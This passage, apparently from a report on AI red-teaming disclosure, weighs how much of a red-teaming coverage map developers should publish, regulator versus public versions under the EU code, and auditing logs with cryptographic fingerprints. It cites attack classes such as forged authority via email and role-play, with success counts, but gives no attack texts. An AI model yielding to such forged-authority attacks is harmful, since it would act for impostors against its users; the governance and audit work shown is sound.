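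A complete map could help attackers. They could see that forged authority through email worked in 13 of 36 attempts and try it first, and the blank cells would show them what the developer hadn't tested. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises organisations to keep red-teaming reports under strict security.

The danger of publishing the map depends on what it contains and when the developer publishes it. The texts of working attacks are much more useful to an attacker than a table of counts. The names of attack classes are seldom secret, and OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in a test collection. A developer can also fix a weakness, or test a blank cell, before publishing. But some weaknesses have no good fix, and the reasons for keeping those secret don't weaken over time.

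Companies may also withhold details for commercial reasons. A collection of working attacks is expensive to build and useful for training, and a map may reveal unannounced tools. Outside testers may also have promised their client confidentiality. But a company could cite the same reasons to hide an embarrassing result. In their question bank, Feffer and colleagues therefore ask the team to justify withholding or delaying any details.

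The EU code handles the conflict by giving different readers different versions. The AI Office receives the full report, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer may remove from it anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary only has to describe the results at a high level, so it may include nothing about coverage.

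A developer could publish considerably more without helping attackers much. It could list the taxonomy version, the surfaces, the excluded cells with reasons, the number of attempts in each cell and the type of judge. It could add the success counts once it has repaired the weaknesses. It would share the attack texts and any unrepaired weaknesses only with a regulator or an auditor.

Merging cells for publication can hide gaps in coverage. If a public table listed Team B's 36 role-play attempts without dividing them by surface, readers couldn't see that none came through email. A developer that has to merge cells should at least say whether any of them were empty.

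Readers of the public version would still have to trust the developer's counts. An auditor with access to the full log could draw a random sample, label it without seeing the developer's labels, and replay some of the attacks on the same version of the system. When the test ends, the developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor could then confirm that the log had not changed since the fingerprint was published. The fingerprint would not reveal attempts that the team had never logged, which is another reason to record attempts automatically.
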